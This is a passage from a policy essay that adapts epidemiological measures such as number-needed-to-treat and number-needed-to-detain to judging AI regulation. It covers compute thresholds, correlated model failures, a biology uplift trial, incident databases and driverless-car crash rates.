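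Epidemiologists have separate measures for this situation. Vancak and Sjölander recommend the ordinary NNT for treatments that everyone must take. For elective treatments, they calculate one NNT for people who chose the treatment and another for people who did not. If only the more careful half of companies has joined a voluntary safety standard with the same 40% effect, the standard prevents one harm per 12,500 deployments among members. Extending it to the other companies would prevent one per 3,125 of their deployments. A legislator who judged a proposed law by the voluntary standard's record would underestimate the law's benefit in the remaining companies by a factor of four.

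Displacement can exceed 100%. If a strict filter drives users from a closely monitored model to one with no safeguards, the rule might cause 12 harms elsewhere for every 10 it prevents. The formula then gives a negative number. Vancak and Sjölander set the NNT to infinity whenever a treatment does no good, which avoids negative values but gives a useless rule and a harmful one the same score. Reporting the change in risk with its sign would distinguish the two.

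### What one deployment is

So far one deployment has meant one product at one company, but the unit could be defined differently. Curl and Rozenshtein distinguish model developers, application deployers, platforms and end users as points where a rule can apply. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that frontier AI laws should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. Each row below describes the same imaginary rule and industry, in which the rule prevents 1.6 of the 10 serious harms that would otherwise occur each year.

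| Unit | Number of units | Harms per unit per year, without the rule | Number needed to regulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 10 | 1 | 6.25 |
| Model | 40 | 1 in 4 | 25 |
| Product | 20,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 12,500 |
| Business customer | 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 625,000 |
| Agent | 50 million | 1 in 5 million | 31 million |

The rule prevents one serious harm for every six developers or 31 million agents it covers, so a supporter can cite the first figure and an opponent can cite the second as the rule's burden. Such a figure is meaningless without its unit, and two rules can be compared only if the analyst uses the same unit for both.

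A good unit has a count that rises and falls with the opportunities for harm, which *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) calls exposure. Agents are a poor unit. If a developer splits one agent's job among three, the number needed to regulate triples even though nothing has become safer. Miles driven are a good unit, which is why Tech Policy Press' *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* treats driverless cars as the one field of AI that mostly avoids the problem.

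Counting users has a different fault, because it can leave out the people at risk. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes people who choose to use AI tools from people whom algorithms affect regardless of their choice. A job applicant whom a hiring system wrongly rejects is not a user of that system, so a denominator of users would not include them.

The units that carry the risk may also differ from the entities that must file reports. In the table, the number needed to regulate is 12,500 when the analyst counts products, but a duty on developers would require 10 companies to file reports. The number needed to regulate also does not measure how many inspections a regulator must make.

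### Thousands of products on one model

The 20,000 products in the table run on 40 models, or 500 products per model, and a flaw in one model could reach all 500 on the same day. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agents built on one base model can fail simultaneously on the same inputs, and that even different base models often share an architecture, training data and training methods. In a white paper covered by Insurance Business' *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*, the reinsurance broker expects flaws in widely used models to cause linked losses across industries and countries. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) reports a finding by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen that apparently independent systems often share infrastructure and data. Buying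 from several suppliers may therefore not help much.

Correlation between harms doesn't by itself change the number needed to regulate, because that number depends on the average count of harms, which is the same whether or not they occur together. Correlation does affect almost everything else a legislator would want to know.

The 20,000 products could fail in two extreme ways, both with a risk of 1 in 2,000 per product per year. If they fail independently, there are about 10 harms a year, nearly always between 4 and 17, and the chance of a year with none is 1 in 22,000. If they all share one flaw, there is a 1-in-2,000 chance each year that every product causes a harm, making 20,000 harms, and otherwise there are none. Both cases average 10 harms a year, and in both the rule must cover 12,500 products to prevent one harm on average. Yet an evaluator who watched the second case for a decade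 would have a 99.5% chance of recording no harm, and might well report that p is zero.

Even a little correlation matters at this scale. If N deployments each cause a harm with probability p, and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, then:

variance of the yearly total = N × p × (1 - p) × (1 + (N - 1) × ρ)

If harms are uncorrelated across products, the standard deviation is about 3 harms around the average of 10. With a correlation of 0.01, it is about 45. An evaluator can then estimate p from a year's data on 20,000 products roughly as precisely as from data on 100 independent products.

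Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, tried to measure how alike models are. They gave seven language models 64 stock-trading scenarios, removed the part of each model's trades that the gap between the price and the stock's true value could explain, and compared what was left across all 21 pairs of models. The variance of a group's average behaviour has two parts:

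variance of the average = (1 - ρ) × σ² / N + ρ × σ²

Here σ² is the variance of a single model's leftover behaviour. Adding models shrinks the term divided by N but not ρσ². Ross and colleagues measured ρσ² at 0.010, against a variance of 0.021 for a single model, so mixing such models would remove at most about half the variance. Pairs of more capable models behaved more alike. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference, so choosing different vendors may do little to diversify behaviour.

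I would not put that correlation into the formula for harms. Seven models make 21 overlapping pairs, so the evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest. The leftover behaviour also includes reactions to price momentum and analysts' views, some of which may be sensible, so agreement between models does not necessarily mean they are making the same mistake.

The same researchers' market simulation raises a more serious problem for the number needed to regulate. When the AI traders had accurate information, replacing random traders with AI traders kept the price closer to the true value. When every trader received the same false commentary, claiming that the stock's true value was 25–30% lower than the displayed figure, the price error grew with the AI traders' share of the market, reaching five to seven times the baseline when all the traders were AI. If real deployments interact like this,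 p rises as more companies adopt similar systems, so a number calculated for 20,000 deployments would be wrong for 200,000.

Shared models do give regulators one advantage, because fixing a flaw in the underlying model protects all 500 products at once, including those of companies that ignore the rule. Protection then depends on whether the developer complies, so a 50% compliance rate among developers has a very different effect from the same rate among companies.

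### Harms of very different size

This metric counts every harm above the threshold equally, whatever its size. Suppose the threshold is a loss of $1 million. Each year, Rule A prevents one loss of $1.1 million for every 5,000 deployments regulated, and Rule B prevents one loss of $1 billion for every 50,000. By this metric, Rule A is ten times as good, but it prevents $220 of losses per deployment, while Rule B prevents $20,000.

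Srivastava and Sah multiply by average severity, which fixes this in principle, but the average may be unknowable. If 999 harms in 1,000 cost $1 million each and the other costs $10 billion, the average is $11 million, and 91% of the total comes from that one disaster. An evaluator who has recorded 100 harms has a 90% chance of not having seen such a disaster, and would then estimate the average at $1 million.

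A less misleading analysis would give a separate number of deployments for each threshold of harm, such as one death, more than 50 deaths or injuries, and $1 billion in damage. It would also use a separate estimate of the rule's effectiveness, e, for each threshold, because a rule that stops most small frauds may do nothing to prevent a mass-casualty attack.

The same caution applies when comparing different kinds of product. Suppose a rule removes 20% of the risk from medical products with a baseline risk of 1 in 200, and 80% of the risk from games with a baseline risk of 1 in 20,000. The relative reduction is four times as large for games, but the number needed to regulate is 1,000 for medical products and 25,000 for games. Relative measures also depend on which outcome the analyst counts, as the blood pressure trials showed. Shannin and Brumback (2021) calculate in *Disagreement Concerning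 Effect-Measure Modification* that, for risks drawn at random, the relative risk of an outcome and the relative risk of avoiding it give different answers one time in six about which of two groups a treatment affects more.

### When the number is larger than the industry

Suppose there are 10 frontier developers and an analyst finds that a rule must cover 5,000 developer-years to prevent one catastrophe. If the rule covers all 10 developers, it prevents an average of 10 / 5,000 = 0.002 catastrophes a year, or one every 500 years.

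That is not a forecast about the next 500 years, since neither the rule nor the technology will stay the same for nearly that long. Because catastrophes are rare, 0.002 is approximately the probability that the rule prevents one in a given year. If e, a and d are the same as before, the baseline risk is 1 in 800 per developer per year, so the industry as a whole has about a 1.25% chance of causing a catastrophe each year. The rule lowers that to 1.05%. Over five years, the rule has about a 1% chance of preventing a catastrophe.

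Opponents can correctly say that the rule has a 99% chance of achieving nothing over those five years, but the same objection applies to most fire doors. A rule that prevents 0.002 events a year saves an average of 2,000 lives a year if each event would kill a million people, and 0.1 if each would kill 50. The number needed to regulate is the same in both cases, so the decision has to rest on the severity and the cost. The number does imply that five years without a catastrophe will be no evidence that the rule worked.

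### A laboratory trial and the case for restricting access

All the figures for AI rules above are invented. A real figure requires a measured difference in risk. A randomized trial provides a starting point for one much-discussed danger, that AI will help amateurs make biological weapons.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them up to eight weeks in a stocked laboratory in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. Nobody taught either group any methods. The tasks stood in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless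 virus that makes cells glow green. The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The number needed to harm is the number of novices who must get AI access for one more to succeed. Here the difference is -1.4 percentage points, or one fewer success for every 72 people with AI. The 95% interval for the difference runs from -9.9 to 6.9 points, which means anything from one fewer success for every 10 people with AI to one more for every 14 or so. Because that interval includes zero, the interval for the number needed to harm passes through infinity, as it did with the sprained ankles.

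| Task | Difference with AI, in percentage points (95% interval) | People given AI per extra success | Smallest such number within the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | -1.4 (-9.9 to 6.9) | None (one fewer per 72) | 14 |
| Cell culture | 13.6 (-1.8 to 28.1) | 7 | 4 |
| Molecular cloning | -2.8 (-14.9 to 9.2) | None (one fewer per 36) | 11 |
| Virus production | 6.3 (-5.2 to 17.8) | 16 | 6 |

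The cell culture result is the most suggestive. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, the difference was 17.2 percentage points, or one extra success for every 6 people, with an interval that excludes zero. But leaving out dropouts removes some of the protection that randomization gives, and when researchers test several tasks, one will sometimes look good by luck.

I think the main result is informative, although Hong and colleagues call the trial underpowered because so few people succeeded. They had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without, a gap of about 22 points. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%, a gap of 15 points. Gaps of that size would mean one extra success for every 5 to 7 people. The trial rules out both, because its upper limit for the gap is 6.9 points.

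The trial does not rule out a large relative increase. The ratio of success rates could be anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62, and outside the trial, where the baseline chance of success is far lower, the ratio is more likely to carry over than the absolute difference. Other results hint that AI did help. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the results, and estimated a ratio of 1.32 for the three core tasks, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. At a baseline of 6.6%, a ratio of 1.32 means one extra success for every 48 people.

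To estimate the effect of restricting access, an analyst has to convert 48, or the interval's worst case of 14, into a figure for the general public. Almost no chatbot users are trying to build a virus, whereas everyone in the trial was trying to complete the tasks. If one user in 10 million were making a serious attempt, then in the worst case a ban would have to cover about 145 million users to prevent one extra success. The one in 10 million is made up, and the answer depends on it as much as it did on p. A success in the trial is also much less than a serious harm, because Hong and colleagues supplied the equipment and materials and split the work into separate tasks, while a real attacker would have to obtain, combine and use everything without getting caught.

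The trial therefore doesn't support the claim that blocking novices from mid-2025 models would have prevented many attacks, though it can't rule out that a block would have prevented some. It also didn't test the restriction that companies actually use, which is to leave the model available and filter dangerous requests. A filter would burden far fewer people than a ban. But at best it would limit would-be attackers to what they could do with the internet alone, so the interval for AI's effect also limits how much good the filter could do.

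That limit applies to novices using the models of summer 2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, because people are getting better at using AI and the models keep improving. The trial also recruited no one who already knew how to culture cells, and such a person might gain more or less from AI than a beginner.

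## Rules for choosing which systems to regulate, judged as predictive tests

Most AI laws impose duties on only a minority of AI systems, which legislators select in advance, usually by how much computing went into them or how large the developer is. In effect, legislators are predicting which systems will cause serious harm, and those predictions can be scored for accuracy. Forensic psychiatrists have scored similar predictions for decades because they help decide which patients are too dangerous to release.

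### The number needed to detain

*Number needed to detain* (Fleminger, 1997), a letter to the British Journal of Psychiatry, adapted the number needed to treat to psychiatric detention. The number needed to detain is the number of people assessed as high-risk whom psychiatrists must detain for a year to prevent one offence. It equals one divided by the positive predictive value, the share of people assessed as high-risk who would otherwise offend.

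Fleminger took an example from the psychiatrist Conor Duggan, in which a test correctly flags 9 of the 10 people who will become violent. In a high-security hospital it also flags 5 harmless people, so the number needed to detain is 14 / 9, or 1.56. In general adult psychiatry it flags 59 harmless people, and the number rises to 68 / 9, or 7.56. The test catches the same share of violent patients in both places, but general psychiatry has many more harmless patients who can be flagged by mistake. Fleminger recommended the figure to psychiatrists who have to explain why they released someone who went on to offend. They might be able to show that, on the evidence they had, preventing that offence would have meant detaining 100 people for a year.

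A test's positive predictive value depends on its sensitivity, its specificity and the base rate. **Sensitivity** is the share of future offenders whom the test flags, **specificity** is the share of everyone else whom it clears, and the **base rate** is the share of the whole group who would offend.

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 - specificity) × (1 - base rate))

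Buchanan and Leese reviewed the research in 2001 and estimated that six people would have to spend a year in detention to prevent one violent act. In *Risk of Violence by Psychiatric Patients* (2008), Buchanan made the same kind of estimate for one widely used tool, the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, which had a sensitivity of 0.73 and a specificity of 0.63. He wrote that at a base rate of 10%, hospitals would have to detain five people to prevent one from acting violently. The formula gives 5.6. The table extends the calculation to rarer harms.

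| Base rate of violence | Number needed to detain if hospitals hold everyone | If they hold only those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 5.9 | 3.5 |
| 10% | 10 | 5.6 |
| 3.6% | 28 | 15 |
| 1% | 100 | 51 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 507 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,014 |

The first three base rates come from Buchanan. The 17% is from a survey that asked people about any violence they had committed in the past year, and the 3.6% is from a drug trial that counted only assaults that involved a weapon or caused serious injury over six months. Because more serious violence is rarer, a hospital has to hold more people to prevent one act of it. The tool at best roughly halves that number, however rare the harm, because it flags a violent person only about twice as often as a nonviolent one (0.73 / 0.37).

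When a harm is rare, almost everyone a test flags is a false alarm, so reducing false alarms improves the test most. Buchanan concluded that a better test would help little when violence is rare, but he based this on an increase in sensitivity. He calculated that, at the 3.6% base rate, a 20% increase would lower the number needed to detain only from 15 to 13. (The formula gives 12.) A 20% increase in specificity would lower it to 10, and a specificity of 0.90 would lower it below 5.

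The largest review in this group gives a much lower number. Fazel, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour*, pooled 73 samples with 24,847 people from 13 countries. For tools that predict violence, the median positive predictive value was 41% and the median number needed to detain was 2. That looks three times as good as Buchanan and Leese's six, but two things flatter it:

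- Violence was common in these samples, with a median base rate of 32%. Holding everybody would have given a number of about 3.
- Across all the samples, researchers followed people for an average of just over four years. If detention had to last that long, each offence prevented would take roughly ten person-years of it, against six in the earlier estimate.

The tools were more useful for deciding whom to release. Of the people they classed as low-risk, 91% committed no violence, or about ten for each person who did. If a hospital had discharged everyone, the ratio would have been about two to one. Fazel and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not support using these tools as the sole basis for detention, sentencing or release.

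### A worked example for AI

Suppose companies run 10,000 AI deployments, of which 5 would cause a serious harm this year, the same base rate of 1 in 2,000 as in the earlier examples. A law covers only the 1,000 deployments that meet some criterion, including 4 of the 5 harmful ones.

| | Would cause a serious harm | Would not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered by the law | 4 | 996 | 1,000 |
| Not covered | 1 | 8,999 | 9,000 |
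| Total | 5 | 9,995 | 10,000 |

The criterion has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, which is better than the violence tool on both counts. Its positive predictive value is still only 0.4%. If regulation worked like detention and stopped every harm it touched, regulators would have to cover 250 deployments to prevent one. If it prevents 40% of them, the law prevents 1.6 harms a year, or one for every 625 deployments it covers:

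number needed to regulate = 1 / (positive predictive value × effectiveness)

Imperfect compliance and displacement would raise the figure, as before.

A law that covered all 10,000 deployments would prevent 2 harms a year, or one for every 5,000 deployments. The selective law would prevent 80% of those harms while covering 10% of the deployments. Extending it to the other 9,000 would prevent another 0.4 harms a year, or one for every 22,500 deployments added.

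A criterion that picked 1,000 deployments at random would also give 5,000, since it would catch half a harmful deployment on average. The drop from 5,000 to 625 therefore comes entirely from better prediction. But a legislature can also get a low number by covering very little. A law that covered 10 deployments, one of them harmful, would have a number needed to regulate of 25 but miss four of the five harms. Anyone who reports the number for a selective rule should also report the rule's sensitivity.

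Nobody can fill in this table for a real AI law. It would take a record of which systems caused serious harm, including the ones the law left out, and the harms that the American laws were mainly written to prevent have not happened. We can still compare legislators' criteria by the mistakes each is likely to produce.

### Training compute as a test

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*). Because these thresholds apply to models, every product built on a model that exceeds one can also become subject to regulation.

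ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* reports arguments for and against the higher threshold. Wiener, the state senator behind California's first attempt at such a law, claimed high specificity for it in 2024, saying it excluded models that, on the evidence then available, could not cause critical harm. Yacine Jernite of the AI company Hugging Face doubted its sensitivity, because developers were getting more out of smaller models and widely used products could do harm without reaching the threshold. The investor Ben Horowitz worried about the consequences of a false alarm, and asked what would happen if curing cancer required a model of size 10^26.

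No publicly available model had reached 10^26 at the time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, has since listed 33 models at or above 10^25 and another 22 that it could not rule out. Two on the list have estimates above 10^26: Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Claude Opus 4. The newest models listed date from mid-2025, so all of these counts are too low for December 2026. Projections give a better idea of the present:

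| Line | Source | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | Epoch AI | About 30 notable models by the start of 2027 (10 to 80 in its alternative scenarios), and over 200 by 2030 |
| 10^25 | *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* | 103 to 306 models by the end of 2028 |
| 10^26 | *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* | 45 to 148 models by the end of 2028 |

The first row comes from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), and the other rows give the 90% intervals from *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). Both forecasts may be too low, because they use a database of notable models, and Epoch AI does not count separate versions built on one training run.

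Outsiders also find it hard to tell whether a model is above the compute threshold, though a regulator can demand the real figure from the developer. Where a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI often infers training compute from benchmark scores. When it checked this method against models with known compute, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2. Those inferred figures also can't be used to test how well compute tracks capability, because Epoch AI derived them from capability in the first place.

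In 2026, a model's compute is only loosely related to how dangerous it is. Compute still separates a spam filter from a frontier model, but it is much less useful for ranking the models near the top. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4 had more pretraining than any earlier model, yet assessments did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Buchanan describes the same effect in psychiatry, where a criminal record is a poor predictor of violence among patients who all have one. Every model above 10^26 FLOP used a lot of compute, so regulators need another measure to tell which of them are dangerous.

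Developers can also get frontier capabilities without crossing the threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) repeats four methods that Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more computing power for each answer. The last is the hardest for current law to cover, because every regime that *Beyond Training* examined counts the computing power used in training, and none imposes duties based on what is used afterwards. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) also foresaw that one company could release a model just under the threshold and somebody else could train it further. It suggested light requirements on the open release of models one or two orders of magnitude below the threshold.

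People who want to change the compute threshold disagree about whether to raise or lower it. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on November 30, 2026 to a proposed cutoff of 10^25 FLOPs, about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 used for the leading models. He argued that it would burden small developers with rules meant for advanced systems, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). By contrast, *Small models, big threats* (2026) found that bad actors could run several kinds of harmful campaign on computing that current limits allow. Limits low enough to stop them would also cover ordinary work, such as predicting protein structures, transcribing calls and training recommendation engines.

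The disagreement depends partly on what makes a model dangerous. If the danger is an absolute ability, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen, the threshold should fall over time, because better training methods give that ability to ever smaller models. *Frontier AI Regulation* made this point in 2023. If the danger lies in being ahead of society's defences, the threshold should rise with the frontier, because society will have had time to adapt to what older models can do. A fixed threshold suits neither view for long, but the EU has so far kept its own. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April that tens of models would soon pass it and that the European Commission had not committed to an update. Two months earlier, Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026) described an internal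 document that postponed the criteria for designating models with systemic risk. Those criteria might have corrected some of the threshold's misclassifications.

### Revenue and capability

A company's revenue is a poor predictor of whether its model is dangerous. A revenue threshold does reduce the cost of false alarms, since a company with more than $500 million a year in revenue can afford to write a safety framework it did not need. Sacks's complaint about small developers is therefore an argument for adding a revenue threshold, which California, New York and Illinois already have. But the threshold can also miss dangerous models. California would not require a laboratory with $5 billion of investment but no product, and so no revenue, to publish a framework, however capable its models were.

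Tests of what a model can do come closest to measuring danger, but they cost the most. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for sorting AI systems into tiers of access, ranks three measures of capability from least to most accurate and expensive: training compute, general benchmarks, and evaluations of dangerous capabilities such as helping with biological weapons. It would use compute as "a floor, not a ceiling" and give the dangerous-capability evaluations the most weight in deciding whether a system belongs in the top tier.

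A rule based on capability still needs a cut-off. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) tries to derive cut-offs for misuse from expected harm, by modelling how an attacker would use a system and under what conditions its developer released it. It gives a minimum threshold for cyberattacks, with large uncertainties. For biology, the data were scarcer and the model lacked a key input, expert estimates of how much AI helps at each stage of an attack.

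### Combining the tests

A rule's accuracy depends heavily on whether a system has to meet one criterion or several. Suppose, in the worked example, that an evaluation of dangerous capabilities is as accurate as the compute threshold and that their errors are independent.

| Rule | Deployments regulated | Harmful ones caught, out of 5 | Number needed to regulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the compute line | 1,000 | 4 | 625 |
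| Above the compute line and fails the evaluation | 102 | 3.2 | 80 |
| Above the compute line or fails the evaluation | 1,898 | 4.8 | 988 |

Requiring both tests cuts false alarms by 90% but lets through more harmful systems. Accepting either test catches more harmful systems but raises more false alarms. California requires both compute and revenue criteria to be met before its framework duties apply, so it accepts more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms. The multi-tiered model assigns each system the highest tier that any criterion indicates, which reduces misses but increases false alarms. In practice, the tests' mistakes would not be independent. Two measures that both track a model's size will tend to miss the same small models, so adding a second test would change the results less than the table suggests.

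The middle row is also the best case for using compute as a first filter. Before a training run, developers know roughly how much compute it will take, and they can easily report the figure. Regulators then need evaluations for 1,000 deployments instead of 10,000. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives governments another reason to evaluate models above the threshold, which is to check some companies' claims that their models have no dangerous capabilities. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) says that compute can trigger scrutiny and some precautions but should not directly determine whether a risk is acceptable.

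A first filter needs high sensitivity above all, because systems it misses are never evaluated. False alarms matter less, provided they lead only to an evaluation. This favors a low compute threshold with light duties attached. The EU sets a low threshold but attaches heavier duties to it, including risk assessment, incident reporting and cybersecurity, which makes its false alarms more burdensome.

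Experts mostly accept compute in the limited role. In autumn 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked 166 experts to rate 98 statements from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) (*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, 2025).

| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Nobody should use compute alone to decide that a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| Compute should identify systems that need further scrutiny | 0.68 |
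| Some thresholds should use training compute | 0.28 |
| There should be a single compute threshold | -0.53 |
| There should be capability thresholds | 1.13 |
| Weaknesses in model evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set and apply | 1.21 |

The experts disagreed more about whether to have compute thresholds at all than about any other statement. Respondents from the private sector leaned slightly against using compute even to select systems for scrutiny (-0.17), while the other respondents favoured it (0.79). Private-sector respondents were also less worried about the weaknesses of evaluations. The last two rows of the table show that the experts prefer evaluations even though they think nobody can yet run them well, which seems a good reason to keep compute as the initial filter for now. Schuett and colleagues call their results suggestive, and they ran the survey before any publicly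 known model had passed 10^26.

### What each kind of mistake costs

The total number of mistakes is a poor basis for choosing a rule here. In the worked example, a law that covered nothing would result in 5 mistakes, compared with 997 for the selective law. The selective law is better only if a missed harm is much worse than a false alarm.

If each serious harm costs $10 million, regulating the 1,000 flagged deployments prevents 1.6 harms and is worth $16,000 per deployment. Regulating the other 9,000 would prevent 0.4 harms and be worth $444 per deployment. The law should therefore cover every deployment if compliance costs less than $444 each, only the flagged ones if it costs between $444 and $16,000, and none if it costs more. If the test had no predictive value, regulating either group would be worth $2,000 per deployment, so the law should cover every deployment if compliance costs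 less than that and none if it costs more.

Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, builds a fuller model of this kind from signal detection theory, which describes how to act on noisy evidence. The two possible mistakes are blocking an innovation that society should have and allowing one that it should not. When wrongly blocking is much less harmful than wrongly allowing, the best policy is a red light (block), and when it is much more harmful, a green light (allow). Between the two, Kaivanto recommends an amber light, meaning wait and monitor. Regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test AI for a limited time on a limited scale, are a way to stay in the amber zone while learning more about how much harm each mistake would do.

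In Kaivanto's model, the amber zone disappears when the evidence is worthless or the public doesn't trust it. Interest groups then act on their own views of the costs and polarize into red and green. This fairly describes some arguments about AI, though the model doesn't determine what the costs are. It also rules out treating either cost as infinite, as the strongest versions of both principles do, because then no evidence could change the decision.

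Drug regulators have the most experience with both mistakes. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) define approval regulation as requiring a company to test a product, then using the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. They argue that the testing and the veto strengthen each other. Companies test more, and more carefully, because they need approval, and they behave well because they will need it again for later drugs. Most of the cost comes from the required experiments rather than the agency's decision, so companies with harmless products pay it too.

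Approval regulation works for drugs because the regulator can identify the product (a molecule) and the company, can see that development and testing are taking place, and knows most of what could go wrong. Liver damage, for example, has its own measurements and statistics, and it shows up in trials often enough to count. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that frontier AI meets these conditions. It is hard to say what the regulated product is, nobody can assign reliable probabilities to many of the harms, the risks may spread from one place to another, and many different parties help build and use a model. The industry's structure may fit better, because they suspect that approval regulation needs a fairly small number of firms, and few can afford to train frontier models.

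Knowing what to count is probably the most serious of these problems for a predictive test. *Certified Safe* (2024), a scheme for approval regulation of frontier AI, describes its tests by sensitivity and specificity, with required levels that depend partly on how much risk a regulator will tolerate. But an AI evaluation measures a stand-in for harm, such as whether a model helps novices with laboratory tasks. Even if a developer showed that the test detects this ability 95% of the time, the regulator would not know what share of future attacks it would have caught.

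### Where the comparison with detention fails

The number needed to detain has no term for effectiveness, because a patient in a locked ward can't assault anyone outside it. A reporting duty, like those in the three American laws, doesn't prevent harm by itself. If such a duty prevented 5% of harms among the 1,000 deployments in the worked example, the number needed to regulate would rise from 625 to 5,000. That is no better than covering every deployment with a rule that prevents 40% of harms, so a weak duty can cancel out the gain from good targeting.

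Duties elsewhere are often weaker still. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that regulate AI but host no frontier developer. Only 22% of the provisions it found were in binding law. Almost none of the bodies that evaluate AI had the power to act on their findings, and outside the EU no jurisdiction placed a binding evaluation duty on model developers. An evaluator without the power to act could identify every dangerous model correctly and still prevent no harm unless someone else acted on its findings. California may be moving toward stronger duties. In November 2026 it released next steps on mandatory safety standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

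Developers can also respond to the test in a way that patients mostly can't. The strongest predictor in tools that predict violence is past behaviour, which nobody can change, but a company can stop a training run at 9 × 10^25 operations to stay under a compute threshold. A threshold that would have caught four out of five harmful systems before the law passed may therefore catch fewer afterwards.

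The comparison is unfair to AI rules in one respect, because their false positives usually do less harm. Each false positive in a hospital is a person who loses a year of freedom for something they would never have done, and detaining six people for one violent act is hard to defend. Most of the 996 false alarms in the worked example would mean some paperwork, an evaluation or a delayed release for a company. So 625 is not a hundred times worse than six, and a legislature could reasonably accept a number in the thousands for a light duty, though it would refuse the same number for a ban.

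## Counting harms and the use of AI that could have caused them

For most uses of AI, public sources give a patchy count of the harms and no count of the exposure, so an analyst can't calculate a baseline risk from them. The number of reported incidents is the product of three quantities, and a rise in any one of them will raise it:

reported incidents = exposure × harms per unit of exposure × share of harms reported

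Criminals increasingly use AI-generated voices and video in investment fraud. The FBI received about 48,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2024 and about 73,000 in 2025, an increase of half, according to figures that Isaak Mengesha and colleagues collected for *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*. But older surveys suggest that only 4.8% of the victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or consumer bureau. If that share had risen to 7.3%, complaints would have grown by half without any increase in victims. The average loss per complaint fell from about $137,000 to about $118,000, which could mean that people reported smaller losses than before or that fraudsters took less from each victim.

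### What incident databases contain

Two public databases try to list AI incidents of every kind. Volunteers submit reports to the AI Incident Database, and human editors sort them. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to find incidents in news coverage. In 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in the OECD's monitor, which also listed 5,312 "hazards" that could have become incidents.

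Much of that gap comes from how the databases count incidents. The OECD software groups news articles within a rolling four-day window, so a lawsuit filed a month after an accident can appear as a second incident. It also picks up trend pieces that describe no particular event. The volunteers' database can undercount harms, because one entry can cover hundreds of separate ones.

An incident has to get through six filters before it appears in either database. Somebody must notice the harm, recognize that AI played a part, record it, and tell someone who makes it public. The database must then pick up the report and judge it to be in scope. If each filter let through 80% of the harms that reached it, the database would contain 26% of all harms. At 85%, it would contain 38%, so the count would rise by 44% with no change in the actual harm. A chatbot that says something shocking to an American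 teenager gets through easily, while a credit-scoring model that quietly penalizes certain postcodes in a country where few journalists write in English probably never will.

Outsiders find most of the incidents that reach the volunteers' database. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, examined 480 of these incidents and found that the organization's own monitoring had detected only 24. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and courts had found the other 95%. The database leaves out problems that companies catch early and fix quietly, so 95% is not the share of all failures that companies miss.

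### Driverless cars, where both numbers exist

Driverless cars are the best-measured case. US companies must report their crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and some of them publish how far their cars have driven. Waymo, the largest US operator, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same cities:

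| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human drivers, crashes per million miles | Reduction | Miles driven per crash avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 320,000 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 760,000 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 4.9 million |

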